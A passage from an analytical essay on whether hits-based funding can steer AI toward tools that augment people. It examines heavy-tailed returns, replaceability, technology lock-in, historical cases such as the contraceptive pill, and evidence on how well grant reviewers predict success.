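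Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, examined 1,808 early investments on AngelList, a platform through which people invest in start-ups. Among investments that made money, a log-normal fitted well up to returns of about ten times the amount invested. Above that, the log-normal fell too quickly, and it made the best investment's return of over 100 times virtually impossible. Othman therefore preferred a power law. His exponent of 2.3 describes the density of returns, and corresponds to a tail index of 1.3 as defined here.

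AngelList also published an analysis of its investors' results that it considered consistent with a density exponent below 2, and so with a tail index below 1. A funder would draw very different conclusions from the two estimates. As Othman points out, an index below 1 has the "unsettling implication" that any early-stage investment is worth making at any price. Many of the returns in his data were estimates for companies that had not yet been sold, and AngelList has a business interest in persuading people to invest broadly.

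In practice no return is unlimited, so a mean always exists, but it can depend mostly on where the ceiling lies. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) cites several large collections of venture returns, one of them with over 27,000 investments, and proposes a power law with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the money invested. If 2.05 is again a density exponent, the tail index is 1.05 and the mean return is

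0.35 × 1.05 ÷ 0.05 = 7.35 times the money invested.

The paper describes unlimited returns as unrealistic and says that the highest returns of the past two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the investment. Cutting the distribution off at 1,000 lowers the mean to about 2.4, and cutting it off at 50 lowers it to about 1.6. About two thirds of the theoretical mean therefore comes from returns above 1,000 times. Such returns are possible, since Othman credits Peter Thiel with making about 2,200 times his money on Facebook, but a funder who relies on them is betting on the least certain part of the distribution.

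### From money to direction

All these figures measure earnings, but the reply to replaceability needs a heavy tail in effects on the direction of technology. If ten million authors bought the writing assistant from the earlier examples, but publishers switched to autonomous agents on the same date as they would have without it, the assistant would have made a fortune without changing that direction. Another assistant might sell only a few hundred copies but have an approval step that every later product adopts. If earnings and influence are only loosely related, a heavy tail in earnings is little evidence of a heavy tail in influence.

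Few organisations record the value of their research, so researchers already use stand-ins for it. Sornette and Zajdenweber used Hollywood films, which they argue resemble research in needing talent, money, patience and luck. They found a tail index of about 1.5 for box-office revenue. *Jurassic Park* took $868 million in 1993, almost forty times as much as the hundredth film on the list. The comparison is suggestive at best, and it still concerns revenue rather than influence.

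Patent citations come closer to measuring influence, since they record which earlier inventions later ones refer to. Silverberg and Verspagen found a tail index between 3 and 5 for these citations. Under a pure power law with that index, the top 1% of patents would receive only about 3 to 5% of all citations, compared with two thirds of the value at an index of 1.1. Citations are a crude measure, because a citation counts the same whether the earlier patent made the later one possible or merely resembled it. But the measure closest to influence has by far the thinnest tail, which is awkward for defenders of hits-based funding.

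A direct test would start with several hundred projects at the moment they applied for funding, including those that later failed. Researchers would record a design choice that each project promoted, such as making an AI system get a person's approval before it acts, and count how many later products adopted it. They could then compare funded projects with those that narrowly missed funding. None of the studies of patents, drugs or start-ups does this. Even a good test would have trouble assessing the hits, because there would be only a handful and most would have no close match for comparison.

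Without such data, one could still argue that influence is likely to be skewed. A small project changes technology only if its design works, people adopt it and competitors copy it, and multiplying several uncertain factors tends to produce skewed results. Scherer and colleagues tested a similar idea for profits, using earlier research on projects at 16 companies. In that research, 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues gave 156 imaginary firms three success rates scattered around these averages and multiplied them by the same potential profit. The top tenth of firms received only 24% of the total, far less than in any of the real samples.

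Outcomes were realistically skewed only when the opportunities themselves were very unequal. In a more detailed simulation, firms raced to exploit new inventions, and Scherer and colleagues looked at the profits of the first firm to succeed in each race. When potential profits were spread evenly over a limited range, the top tenth of these winners took 23 to 27% of the total. When potential profits were skewed, the top tenth took 32 to 55% if the number of competitors did not depend on the size of the prize, and 26 to 40% if larger prizes drew more competitors.

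Scherer and colleagues inferred that the sizes of real opportunities are skewed and that larger ones probably do not attract more competitors. This is mild, indirect support for hits-based funding, which fails if the most valuable projects are also the most replaceable. However, when the number of firms in the simulation did not depend on the size of the prize, each race had about five, so a firm usually had rivals attempting the same thing. The corresponding question about influence is whether some moments in the history of technology matter vastly more than others.

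### What Petrov's decision can support

Lichkovski believes that influence on technology is heavy-tailed, and his main example is Petrov, who correctly dismissed the missile warning of 1983. The early-warning system had reported five incoming American missiles, and Petrov's orders were to report an attack to his superiors. Lichkovski thinks that a report would have led to full nuclear retaliation. That may be too strong, but the example works even if retaliation was much less likely. If there was a 0.8 probability that Petrov's superiors would have dismissed the warning themselves, his counterfactual share would be 20% of the value of avoiding a nuclear war, which is still enormous.

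The example is much weaker as evidence about funding. Petrov was a military officer on duty, not a project that anyone could have funded. The false alarm might have come on another officer's shift, so no funder could have picked him out beforehand. Lichkovski also chose the case because of how much was at stake, so it doesn't show how many other decisions had no effect. Petrov affected whether a country used its nuclear weapons, not which technology people developed.

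Lichkovski's example of movable type is more relevant. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far less effect in China because they needed type for thousands of characters. The same technology did lead to different outcomes, but the difference came from the writing system, which no small project could have changed.

A defender of Lichkovski could reasonably reply that a few clear cases like Petrov's, in which one person's decision mattered greatly, are enough to weaken Barnett and colleagues' sweeping claim that technology's course is largely fixed. A hits-based funder also doesn't need to know in advance who will matter. Petrov could overrule the computer because the warning system's designers had left a person to judge the alarm before passing it on. A funder could support similar designs without knowing who would be on duty or when.

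That answer gives a funder something to act on, even though the accident itself can't be repeated. It still leaves open how often such a safeguard matters, which a funder would need to know at least roughly to compare it with other grants.

### Skewed success from ordinary talent

Even where success is heavy-tailed, the people behind the hits may not be exceptional. In *Talent vs Luck* (2018), Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda simulated the careers of 1,000 people over 40 years. Talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and everyone began with 10 units of capital. Lucky and unlucky events moved around at random. A lucky event doubled a person's capital with a probability equal to their talent, while an unlucky one always halved it.

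In one typical run, the 20 richest people ended with 44% of all the capital. The richest person had 2,560 units of capital and a talent of 0.61, barely above average, while the most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit.

Companies can diverge in the same way. Scherer and colleagues simulated 100 identical companies whose value grew by about 1% a month on average, with random swings as large as those of real technology shares. After ten years, the top ten companies held 67% of the total value, close to the 62% in the real sample. One company that ranked second after four years fell to 28th by the end, while another rose from 23rd to fifth.

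A funder should therefore be wary of treating one great success as proof of great ability. But ability was still a useful guide in the simulation. Over 100 runs, the most talented people ended with about 63 units on average, compared with 33 for people of average talent, so backing them would have nearly doubled the expected result. Pluchino and colleagues stress that people with a talent above 0.8 came first in only 3% of runs, but such people made up only about 2% of the population. They won roughly in proportion to their numbers, and most winners had moderate talent largely because most people did.

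Pluchino and colleagues also used the model to compare ways of funding research. Without funding, 32% of people with talent above 0.7 finished with more capital than they started with. Giving everyone one unit of capital every five years raised this to 69%. Giving five units every five years to each person in the most successful quarter cost more in total but raised it only to 41%.

The apparently strong case for spreading money evenly depends on how the paper counts successes. In the run it describes in detail, about 16% of people had no lucky or unlucky events. Without funding, these people end with exactly 10 units and count as failures, but one extra unit makes each of them a success. A hits-based funder cares about the total value produced, which this test does not measure. The model also leaves out replaceability, because one person's success never takes an opportunity from anyone else.

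The assumption that talent follows a bell curve is also open to question. *Sustainable Venture Capital* (2022) describes a study of 12,000 firms by Crawford and colleagues, who found that 48 of 49 variables, including the skills, contacts and money available to firms, were highly skewed. If so, some of the inequality in results may be there from the start. In the Norwegian data, Karlsen and colleagues attribute around 40% of the variance in returns to lasting differences between investors, which would be surprising if luck explained everything. They could not see which companies each investor had turned down, so they cannot fully separate skill at choosing companies from skill at improving them.

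## How a small project can change what others would not

Even if influence on technology is heavy-tailed, the reply to replaceability works only if some projects have pivotal leverage, meaning that a small effort can change a large outcome that others would not have changed. Such a project has both a large effect and few substitutes, and many projects have only one of these.

Hall's process for smelting aluminium had a large effect, but Héroult was a ready substitute for Hall. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, mentions that the hands of some early clocks, including Uccello's 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, turned anticlockwise, and that this convention died out after about 1550. A clockmaker who had saved it would illustrate the opposite case, because he might have done something nobody else would have, but people would tell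 the time no better today.

A small project could meet both conditions in at least four ways. It could enter a field that others avoid, arrive before a standard becomes fixed, keep an alternative going until it can compete, or show that something works so that larger organisations take it up.

### Katharine McCormick and the pill

In the early 1950s, American drug companies had commercial reasons to avoid contraception. PBS's *G.D. Searle Develops the Pill* explains that thirty states still had laws against birth control and that companies feared a boycott by Catholics, who made up a quarter of the population. Executives at G. D. Searle also doubted that a healthy woman would take a pill every day. When the biologist Gregory Pincus asked Searle to fund research on an oral contraceptive, the company refused.

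Governments also withheld support. *The Story Of The Pill*, in American Heritage, reports that religious opposition in the United States kept public money from any research aimed at controlling fertility. *Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002) recounts that Britain's Medical Research Council refused in 1956 to sponsor any monitoring of the new drug because it considered the subject too politically and morally sensitive.

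McCormick, a biology graduate with an enormous fortune, had none of these worries. After meeting Pincus and the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, she wrote him a cheque for $40,000 and eventually gave nearly $2 million. Philanthropy Roundtable calls her the "sole and entire funder" of the work.

Searle would not pay for Pincus's work on a contraceptive pill, but it gave him samples of the hormone he tested, and it had earlier financed some of his research and hired him as a consultant. The science was also well advanced. Researchers in Pennsylvania had used progesterone to stop rabbits from ovulating in 1937. In 1951, chemists at Syntex and at Searle each made a synthetic hormone that later went into contraceptive pills, according to *A detailed review of pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics of progestogens in oral contraception*. *The clinical relevance of progestogens in hormonal contraception*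 reports that Schering developed a closely related hormone in Germany the same year. Pincus therefore had the easier task of testing a drug rather than inventing one.

Another donor might even have funded the project. In an oral history at Columbia University, Mary Lasker, a wealthy supporter of medical research, said she would very much have liked to be involved. But she said this after the pill had succeeded, so it is weak evidence that she would have paid for it beforehand.

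The pill would probably have come without McCormick, but later. Searle began selling the hormone in 1957 as a treatment for menstrual disorders, and by 1959 over 500,000 American women were taking it, according to the figure Junod and Marks found most often. Many wanted it for contraception, and PBS credits their demand with changing Searle's mind about the market. Without McCormick, Searle might well have sold the same drug for the same disorders and discovered the same demand. But doctors knew the drug could prevent pregnancy partly because publications around the world had reported Pincus's research. The trials also produced the combined pill by accident. According to O&G Magazine's *Making headlines*, the hormone turned out to contain a little oestrogen, which gave better control of women's cycles.

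Even a short delay would have mattered. Within two years of the pill's approval in 1960, 1.2 million American women were taking it daily. If McCormick brought it forward by only one year, she added roughly 1.2 million woman-years of use in the United States alone, for less than $2 each. The benefit was smaller than if all of these women had otherwise gone without contraception, because many would have used another method. Her counterfactual share would also be less than 2%, or one year of the more than sixty since approval. But very few people could have had an effect of that size for $2 million, so McCormick is a good example of pivotal leverage even on these sceptical assumptions.

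Funding a field that others avoid is a mistake if they avoid it for a good reason. Edward Tyler, a Los Angeles physician who had treated nearly 200 patients with the new hormones, reported in 1958 that 30 to 40% had abnormal bleeding, though he later told the American drug regulator that his concerns had been resolved. Carstens reports in *Birth of The Pill, 1956–1960* that critics also thought the clinical trials exploited the Puerto Rican women who took part. In 1952, an observer could not easily have distinguished prejudice against contraception from justified caution about giving hormones to healthy people.

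### Ten early users

A project can also matter by arriving early if its technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people use it. This may happen because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from having what everyone else has. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that chance events can then decide which of two technologies takes over.

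Suppose authors choose between an augmentation tool and an autonomous writing agent. They arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever is better for them at that moment, and keep it. Half prefer the tool and half prefer the agent. With the payoffs that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts from Arthur, an author's preferred technology is worth 10 at the start and the other is worth 8, and each previous user adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. An author who prefers the agent will still take the tool if

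8 + 0.1 × (tool users) > 10 + 0.1 × (agent users),

which happens once the tool is more than 20 users ahead. From then on everybody takes the tool, so its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if the agent gets more than 20 ahead.

Until one side reaches a lead of 21, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a coin toss. (An author who finds the two equally good follows their own preference.) If the tool's lead is x, its chance of winning is

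(x + 21) ÷ 42.

With no lead, the tool has a 50% chance of winning the market. If a funder recruits ten users for it before anyone else arrives, that chance rises to 31 ÷ 42, or 74%. On average, 441 authors choose a tool before the market locks in, so ten users are a small share of the total.

The result changes if authors lean towards the agent. The formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* covers uneven preferences and gives these chances.

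| Authors who prefer the tool | Tool wins with no head start | Tool wins with ten early users | Share of wins due to the early users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 32% |
| 48% | 16% | 39% | 60% |
| 45% | 1.5% | 11% | 87% |

When only 45% of authors prefer the tool, nearly all of its wins are due to the funder, but it rarely wins. This route therefore works best when the two technologies are close to evenly matched. The funding also has to come early. If the agent is already 100 users ahead, ten extra users for the tool leave it 90 behind, and every later author still takes the agent. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has lost in this way, but very large ones may drive out the winner.

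Delay also raises the cost of helping a technology that starts out worse but improves faster. In another of Arthur's examples, all users have the same preferences. One technology is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each previous user, and the other is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each. Without a subsidy, nobody chooses the second one, although it would eventually be better for everyone. A funder who starts immediately and pays each user just enough to make up the difference has to pay 20 users a total of 63 units. If the funder waits until 100 people have chosen the first technology, it has to pay 54 users a total of about 435 units.

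Puffert describes an objection to this from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. If the second technology is better in the long run, its owner could sell it below cost at first and make a profit later. If a company would do this anyway, the philanthropist is replaceable. A funder's opportunity is therefore mostly in technologies that nobody owns, such as open standards, or whose advantages companies have failed to foresee. Puffert thinks poor foresight is common with new products. But the funder may lack foresight too, and could help lock in a worse technology.

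Historians disagree about how often lock-in has done real damage. The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David thinks won because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on it first. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that typewriter makers could have trained typists themselves and that the rival Dvorak keyboard is at most 2 to 6% more efficient. They offer no evidence that makers did so, but if they are right about the efficiency, QWERTY is like the clocks in that it is very hard to replace and replacing it would bring little benefit.

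George Stephenson is a clearer example of one person's lasting influence. He built early railways to the gauge he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, though engineers have usually favoured a wider one. Arthur suggests that the loss of steam cars may have been more serious, since petrol cars took a decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two of their designs were temporarily better.

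Lock-in is weaker when people can easily switch. In Arthur's model, users keep what they choose, but an author can cancel a software subscription in a few minutes. Early adoption of a writing assistant would matter more if authors stored years of notes in its format, or if publishers built their editing systems around it.

### Who paid for cheap solar power

Drago wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy, which investors and governments sustained for decades while fossil fuels were cheaper. Sustaining an uncompetitive technology can make sense because producing more of it can make it cheaper.

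Suppose a solar panel costs $100 at first, the competing source of power costs the equivalent of $10, and the cost of panels falls by a fifth whenever total production doubles, which is roughly the rate at which real panels have fallen in price. The first three doublings take total production from one unit to eight and cut the cost to about $51. Reaching $10 takes a little over seven more doublings, and by then manufacturers have made nearly 1,300 units. A small funder could pay for the early doublings, when a few sales bring a large fall in price, but somebody with far more money has to pay for the rest.

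Solar power grew mainly through state support. Drago credits the space race with providing an early market for renewable energy. Germany later guaranteed solar panel owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years, and Chinese manufacturers expanded with government support. Drago's example shows that people can steer technology, but it is poor evidence that small projects can do so by funding the technology themselves.

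Small groups did influence what governments paid for. In the early 1990s, a citizens' association in the German city of Aachen campaigned for a tariff that would cover the full cost of solar power. The city adopted one, other towns copied it, and a national law applied a similar principle in 2000. The association had very little money compared with what German electricity customers went on to spend on solar power. How much of that spending it caused is uncertain, because Germany had guaranteed a lower price for renewable electricity since 1991, and there were other campaigners and sympathetic politicians. The association may have made support for solar power more generous, or brought it forward by a few years.

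An augmentation tool such as a writing assistant may run on the same underlying model as the agent that replaces the author, so improvements to that model would help both. Solar panels did not have this problem, because making them cheaper did not make coal cheaper. The faster feedback that Drago expects from customers would help the assistant compete with the agent only if the lessons are hard to transfer, such as knowing when an author wants advice or wants to be left alone.

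### Wheat as a demonstration

Larger organisations sometimes have the money to do something but doubt that it will work, and a small project can matter by removing that doubt. The Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields in poor countries from the 1960s, is probably the most celebrated case. Admirers credit it with saving over a billion people from starvation.

The Rockefeller Foundation began an agricultural programme with the Mexican government in 1943. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues bred disease-resistant wheat with short stems that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Farmers in Mexico got much higher yields from it. India and Pakistan imported large quantities of the seed in the mid-1960s, and their governments helped farmers buy the fertiliser it needed.

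Others could have done parts of this without the foundation. The Mexican government was a partner from the beginning. Orville Vogel, an American government scientist, was already breeding wheat in Washington State with Norin 10, the Japanese variety that supplied the genes for short stems. The Ford Foundation joined Rockefeller in paying for the rice research institute in the Philippines that produced the best-known new rice. Some historians also doubt that the seeds deserve so much of the credit. India's harvests would have recovered with any seed after the severe droughts of 1965 and 1966, and irrigation, fertiliser and guaranteed prices also raised production.

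These doubts make the figure of a billion lives a poor measure of what the foundation added. If another breeder would have combined the same traits five years later, the foundation contributed five years of better harvests, including some in years when India was short of food. That could still be an enormous return on a research programme. But the case is less clear than McCormick's, because governments were already willing to pay for agricultural research but avoided research on contraception.

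A demonstration adds little if the larger organisation would soon have learned the same thing itself. It can also influence others in a way the funder did not intend. If a small team shows that authors will pay for a writing assistant that learns their style, a large company may copy the style learning but leave out the features that keep authors in control.

### When a large prize attracts rivals

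The most valuable projects might also be the easiest to replace, because they may attract more rivals. Suppose each rival has an independent 20% chance of producing the same result. The chance that nobody else produces it is 80% with one rival and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) with ten. Ignoring delay, a success worth 100 units with one rival adds 80 units on average, while a success worth 500 with ten rivals adds only about 54.

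Rivals respond to how large a prize looks, which can be very different from how large it is. While Searle's executives saw no market for a contraceptive pill, McCormick had hardly any competition. According to Case Western Reserve University, Searle was making $24 million a year in net profit from the pill by 1964, and Syntex, Ortho, Wyeth and Parke Davis had soon entered the market. Someone offering to fund a new contraceptive pill in 1964 would have been far easier to replace than McCormick was, even though the pill's value was by then much better established.

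A hit is therefore likely to be less replaceable than an ordinary project if other people underestimated it or could not profit from it, and more replaceable if its value was obvious from the start. Scherer and colleagues' simulations mildly support the more hopeful view that hits are less replaceable. But the controversy and low profits that keep others from pursuing an idea may also put off users and the companies that would have to spread it. Searle was wrong about what women wanted, but a funder looking for neglected ideas will also find many that people neglect because they don't want them.

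### What a large company would leave out

For augmentation tools, it helps to ask of each feature whether others would build it anyway. A large AI company would probably build a writing assistant that remembers an author's style, because the author would be less likely to leave. It would probably also make the assistant ask for permission before deleting a manuscript or sending it to a publisher, because such mistakes lose customers and lead to lawsuits. A funder who pays for these features may get them to authors a little sooner.

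The company has less reason to let authors move everything the assistant has learned about them to a competitor's product, or to let the assistant run entirely on an author's own computer, where the company can't charge for each use or learn from the drafts. Teaching authors to write better may even reduce the assistant's sales. These are guesses based on incentives, and a company might offer any of these features to win over suspicious customers. But a small project seems more likely to change what others would not by working on these features than by working on style or memory.

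Drago's proposals divide in a similar way. Large companies have strong reasons to offer personal AI models, as Workshop Labs hopes to do, but they may leave out his condition that the user alone controls the model. He also wants powerful AI for narrow scientific problems and gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as the example to follow. But Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, so large companies already do some of this work. His proposal to spread AI across computers that individuals and small groups control looks harder to replace where it would take revenue from the companies that own the largest data centres, although some large companies already publish models that anyone can download and run.

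If companies omit a feature because it would lose them money, it will not spread just because a small team has built it. A writing assistant that lets authors take their data elsewhere gives its own users some freedom, but other authors gain it only if competing products accept the same files. The team might persuade publishers that have not yet chosen their systems to require a common format, or show that authors will pay more for an assistant they can leave. Otherwise it may have built something that nobody else would have built but that affects only its own customers.

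## Recognising likely hits before funding them

A funder who wants a writing assistant that authors can easily leave may hear from several teams and have to choose among them. Premise 3, that a funder can hold enough of the right bets, is more plausible if the funder can do better than choosing by lottery.

### Ten hits among a thousand proposals

Suppose 1,000 teams apply for money and ten of them, or 1%, would produce hits. The funder's screen passes 70% of the hits and 10% of the other projects. Seven hits and 99 other projects pass, so the share of hits among them is

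7 ÷ (7 + 99) = 6.6%.

Each grant is now 6.6 times as likely to be a hit as one chosen at random. But more than nine in ten of the grants will still not be hits, and the funder has unknowingly rejected three hits.

When hits are rare, a funder gains most by getting better at turning down ordinary projects. If the screen caught those three and so passed all ten hits, but still passed 10% of the rest, the share of hits among the projects it passed would rise only to 9.2%. If it still passed 70% of the hits but only 2% of the rest, the share would rise to 26%.

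A screen also reduces the share of its value that each hit must keep for the portfolio to match safe grants. In the earlier portfolio, which had one hit worth 1,000 units in every 100 grants, that share was 20% if the smaller successes kept nothing. With 6.6 hits in every 100 grants, it falls to about 3%. This assumes that the hits a screen can find are no easier to replace than the ones it misses.

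The figures of 70% and 10% are invented. Researchers have studied how well real screens work, most closely in medical research.

### Reviewers at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of scientists score its grant applications, and each score becomes a percentile, with 0 the best. In a 2015 study, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers learned anything from a proposal that they could not have learned from the applicant's CV. They examined 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008, comparing grants that the same committee had judged in the same year and controlling for each applicant's publications, previous grants, experience and institution.

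Grant reviewers apparently recognised likely hits in advance. A score about ten points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the research. The difference was larger for the most successful work, with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year. This is good news for hits-based funding, since one might have expected committees to reward safe proposals and miss the outstanding ones.

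The advantage was concentrated among the very best scores. Grants near the 0th percentile produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than those near the 10th, a difference roughly equal to the average for all grants. But even twice the average is only one such paper for every ten grants. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference almost disappeared.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. In this group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

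The two analyses are compatible. In the reanalysis, each extra percentile point was associated with about ten fewer citations, but grants with the same score often differed by hundreds. A small average advantage helps an agency that makes thousands of grants a year, but a foundation that makes twenty would barely notice it. Fang and colleagues also mainly tested whether scores could separate the upper half of grants from the lower half, whereas a hits-based funder cares about the top of the distribution, where Li and Agha found the scores most informative.

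Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither can show how many hits the NIH rejected. They probably also understate how well reviewers can judge applications, because the committees had already rejected many of the weakest ones, which are presumably the easiest to judge.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick the best 20% of applications and then award the money among them by lottery, and *Research Funding* argues for such a lottery at greater length. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses one for some of its grants. A funder looking for hits would lose more from this than most funders, because it would ignore the information in the very best scores. But a small lottery that included rejected proposals would show the funder what its screening was missing.

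### Business plans in Nigeria

Citations may be a poor guide to niche steering projects, many of which are start-ups that need customers. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone studied a Nigerian competition for new and growing businesses that attracted nearly 24,000 applications. After a first round of basic scoring and a training course, about 4,500 applicants submitted detailed business plans, which averaged 13,000 words. Twenty judges with experience of business in Nigeria scored the plans on ten criteria. The 1,200 winners received an average of almost $50,000.

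Three years later, the judges' scores did not predict the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits, even though some businesses had done much better than others. Among the winners still operating, a firm at the 90th percentile of profits earned about 100 times as much as one at the 10th.

McKenzie and Sansone then tried to do better with statistics. Machine-learning models given 566 facts about each applicant were no more accurate overall than simple models with a handful of variables. A single test of abstract reasoning often did just as well, according to a World Bank blog post about the study. The best models could identify in advance only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth. Picking a tenth of the firms at random would find 10% of those top firms, so the models were perhaps twice as good as chance.

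The judges were at a disadvantage because they read anonymous plans and never met the applicants, although McKenzie and Sansone doubt that this explains the result. In a similar study in Ghana, judges could predict success to some extent. The Nigerian organisers chose 720 of the winners by lot, and McKenzie had earlier shown that winning by lot raised survival, employment, sales and profits. A funder can therefore do good even if it can't tell which recipients will do best, but this supports spreading money widely more than searching for hits.

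A funder may learn more from what applicants do after a setback. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced repeated attempts in three datasets, including 776,721 NIH applications and the careers of some 250,000 people involved in start-ups. Among people who had failed many times, they compared those who eventually succeeded with those who never did. The two groups performed about equally well on their first attempt but had begun to diverge by their second failure. Those who later succeeded were trying again faster each time, and their next attempt tended to be better.

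This suggests giving many teams a little money and deciding on larger grants after seeing how they respond to problems. But the evidence is weaker for funders than it looks, because the improvement between the first and second NIH applications was only marginally significant. Success at the NIH also meant winning a grant, and a team can become very good at raising money without doing research that changes the course of technology.

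### Newer forecasting tools

AI systems can now read far more about a proposal than a busy grantmaker would. In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells such a system, used it to assess 18 AI safety projects seeking donations. The system estimated the chance that outsiders would act on each project's future work by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, made a partial donation or made a full one. The estimate for giving nothing allowed for the possibility that others would step in.

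The difference between a project's forecast chance of success with no donation and with the full amount is an estimate of what the money would change. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the system put the chance that two official proceedings would cite its journalism at 78% without the donation and 81% with it. For the campaign group ControlAI, the chance of enlisting 250 parliamentarians was 39% without the donation and 70% with it. Tarbell was more likely to succeed, but a donor who wanted to make a difference might choose ControlAI.

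That is the right distinction, but nobody will know how accurate the forecasts are until 2029. The system never contacted the applicants. Each project had a different target, so a gain of 31 percentage points for one may be worth less than a gain of three for another. The estimated chances of meeting the target with the full donation ranged from 15% to 83%, so the exercise concerned moderately likely achievements, not the rare and enormous ones that hits-based funding depends on.

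*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026), a preprint from October, makes more ambitious claims. Gracia, who works for the French company Loxyn, tested an unpublished program that tries to spot growing topics in medical research. He counted a topic as a success if its yearly number of publications tripled within three years and reached at least 100. For 2017 to 2022, 71% of the topics the program listed succeeded. Among the topics that each of eight research funders had named in the most grants, 21 to 36% succeeded, depending on the funder. The rate for topics drawn at random from the program's list of candidates was 22%.

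Gracia calls this part of the work exploratory and acknowledges that it does not show his program can pick research better than the world's largest funders. He developed the program knowing which topics had grown, and outsiders can't inspect how it works or which topics it considered. He matched topics to grants by exact name, which misses grants that describe the same work in other words. Funders also don't choose research to increase the number of publications. A fairer test will come in 2029 and 2030, when the results of forecasts he has already sealed are due.

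Gracia also mentions a more modest result by Khanbayov and Kurban, who fixed their criteria on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Their method picked 63% of the topics that qualified as emerging. Of all the topics it picked, 27% qualified, compared with 13.5% of all topics. These figures imply that it also picked about 27% of the topics that did not qualify. If a funder's screen worked equally well on the 1,000 proposals from the earlier example, only 2.3% of the proposals it picked would be hits.

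### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The Long-Term Future Fund is a closer comparison because it makes small grants to individuals and young organisations, many of them working on AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere examined the outcomes of grants from two rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23 mostly from brief internet searches.

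| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Nearly half of the grants did at least as well as expected, or about two thirds if one ignores those with little information. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

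One commenter instead wondered whether so many successes meant that the fund was taking too little risk. A funder could achieve a high success rate by choosing projects that look normal and safe, and so miss the outliers that supply most of the value. In the earlier power-law example with a tail index of 1.1, a screen that removed the one project in 160 worth more than 100 units would lower the average from 11 units to 4.1. A funder skilled enough to double the average value of the remaining projects would still do worse than a lottery over all the projects. The commenter thought it implausible that the Long-Term Future Fund was doing worse than a lottery.

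Sempere replied that a low success rate is a good sign only in special circumstances, such as when a funder must choose between projects that rarely succeed but are very valuable when they do and projects that are sure to succeed but worth little. If impact follows a power law, seeing a few successes should usually make us more optimistic about a funder. Failure alone does not show that a funder is bold, since a careless funder would also fail often.

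The success rate doesn't show whether funders can recognise likely hits, because Sempere compared each grant with its own purpose. A small conference that went slightly better than planned and a project that changed a whole field would both count as more successful than expected. As the commenter pointed out, the results are consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the value. Sempere agreed that the lack of a measure of total value was one of the weaker parts of the review.

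He did find that people with experience of the work they proposed did noticeably better than others. He imagines people first doing something unpaid, showing that they can do it, and then getting a grant to continue. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000 when his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. But he was already making videos and had around $12,000 a year from supporters, so some of these might have appeared without the grant. A track record is evidence that the work is likely to succeed, and often also that it has a good chance of continuing without the funder.

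### The optimizer's curse

Even a funder whose estimates are right on average will tend to be disappointed by the projects it chooses, because the projects with the highest estimates are often ones it has overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 proposals are each worth exactly 10 units, and the errors in the funder's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will average about 22.5, so a funder that picks that project will expect about 22.5 units and get 10.

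Gracia had the same problem when testing methods for his program. He shuffled the results at random 20,000 times, so that no method could have real skill, and recorded the best method's score each time. A random draw would find about 27 successful topics in 120 attempts, but the best method on the shuffled results sometimes found as many as 47. On the real results, the combination of methods he chose after seeing the scores found 88, and the same procedure run blind found 82.

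The remedy is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical project, and to move it further the less reliable it is. In a heavy-tailed distribution the correction can be enormous. Take the earlier log-normal example, where the median project is worth 1 and the natural logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the errors in the funder's estimates, also measured in logarithms, have the same spread. The expected true value of a project is then

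2.72 × √estimate.

A project that the funder estimates at 10,000 has an expected value of about 270, and one estimated at 100 has an expected value of about 27. The first project is still better, but by a factor of ten instead of 100.

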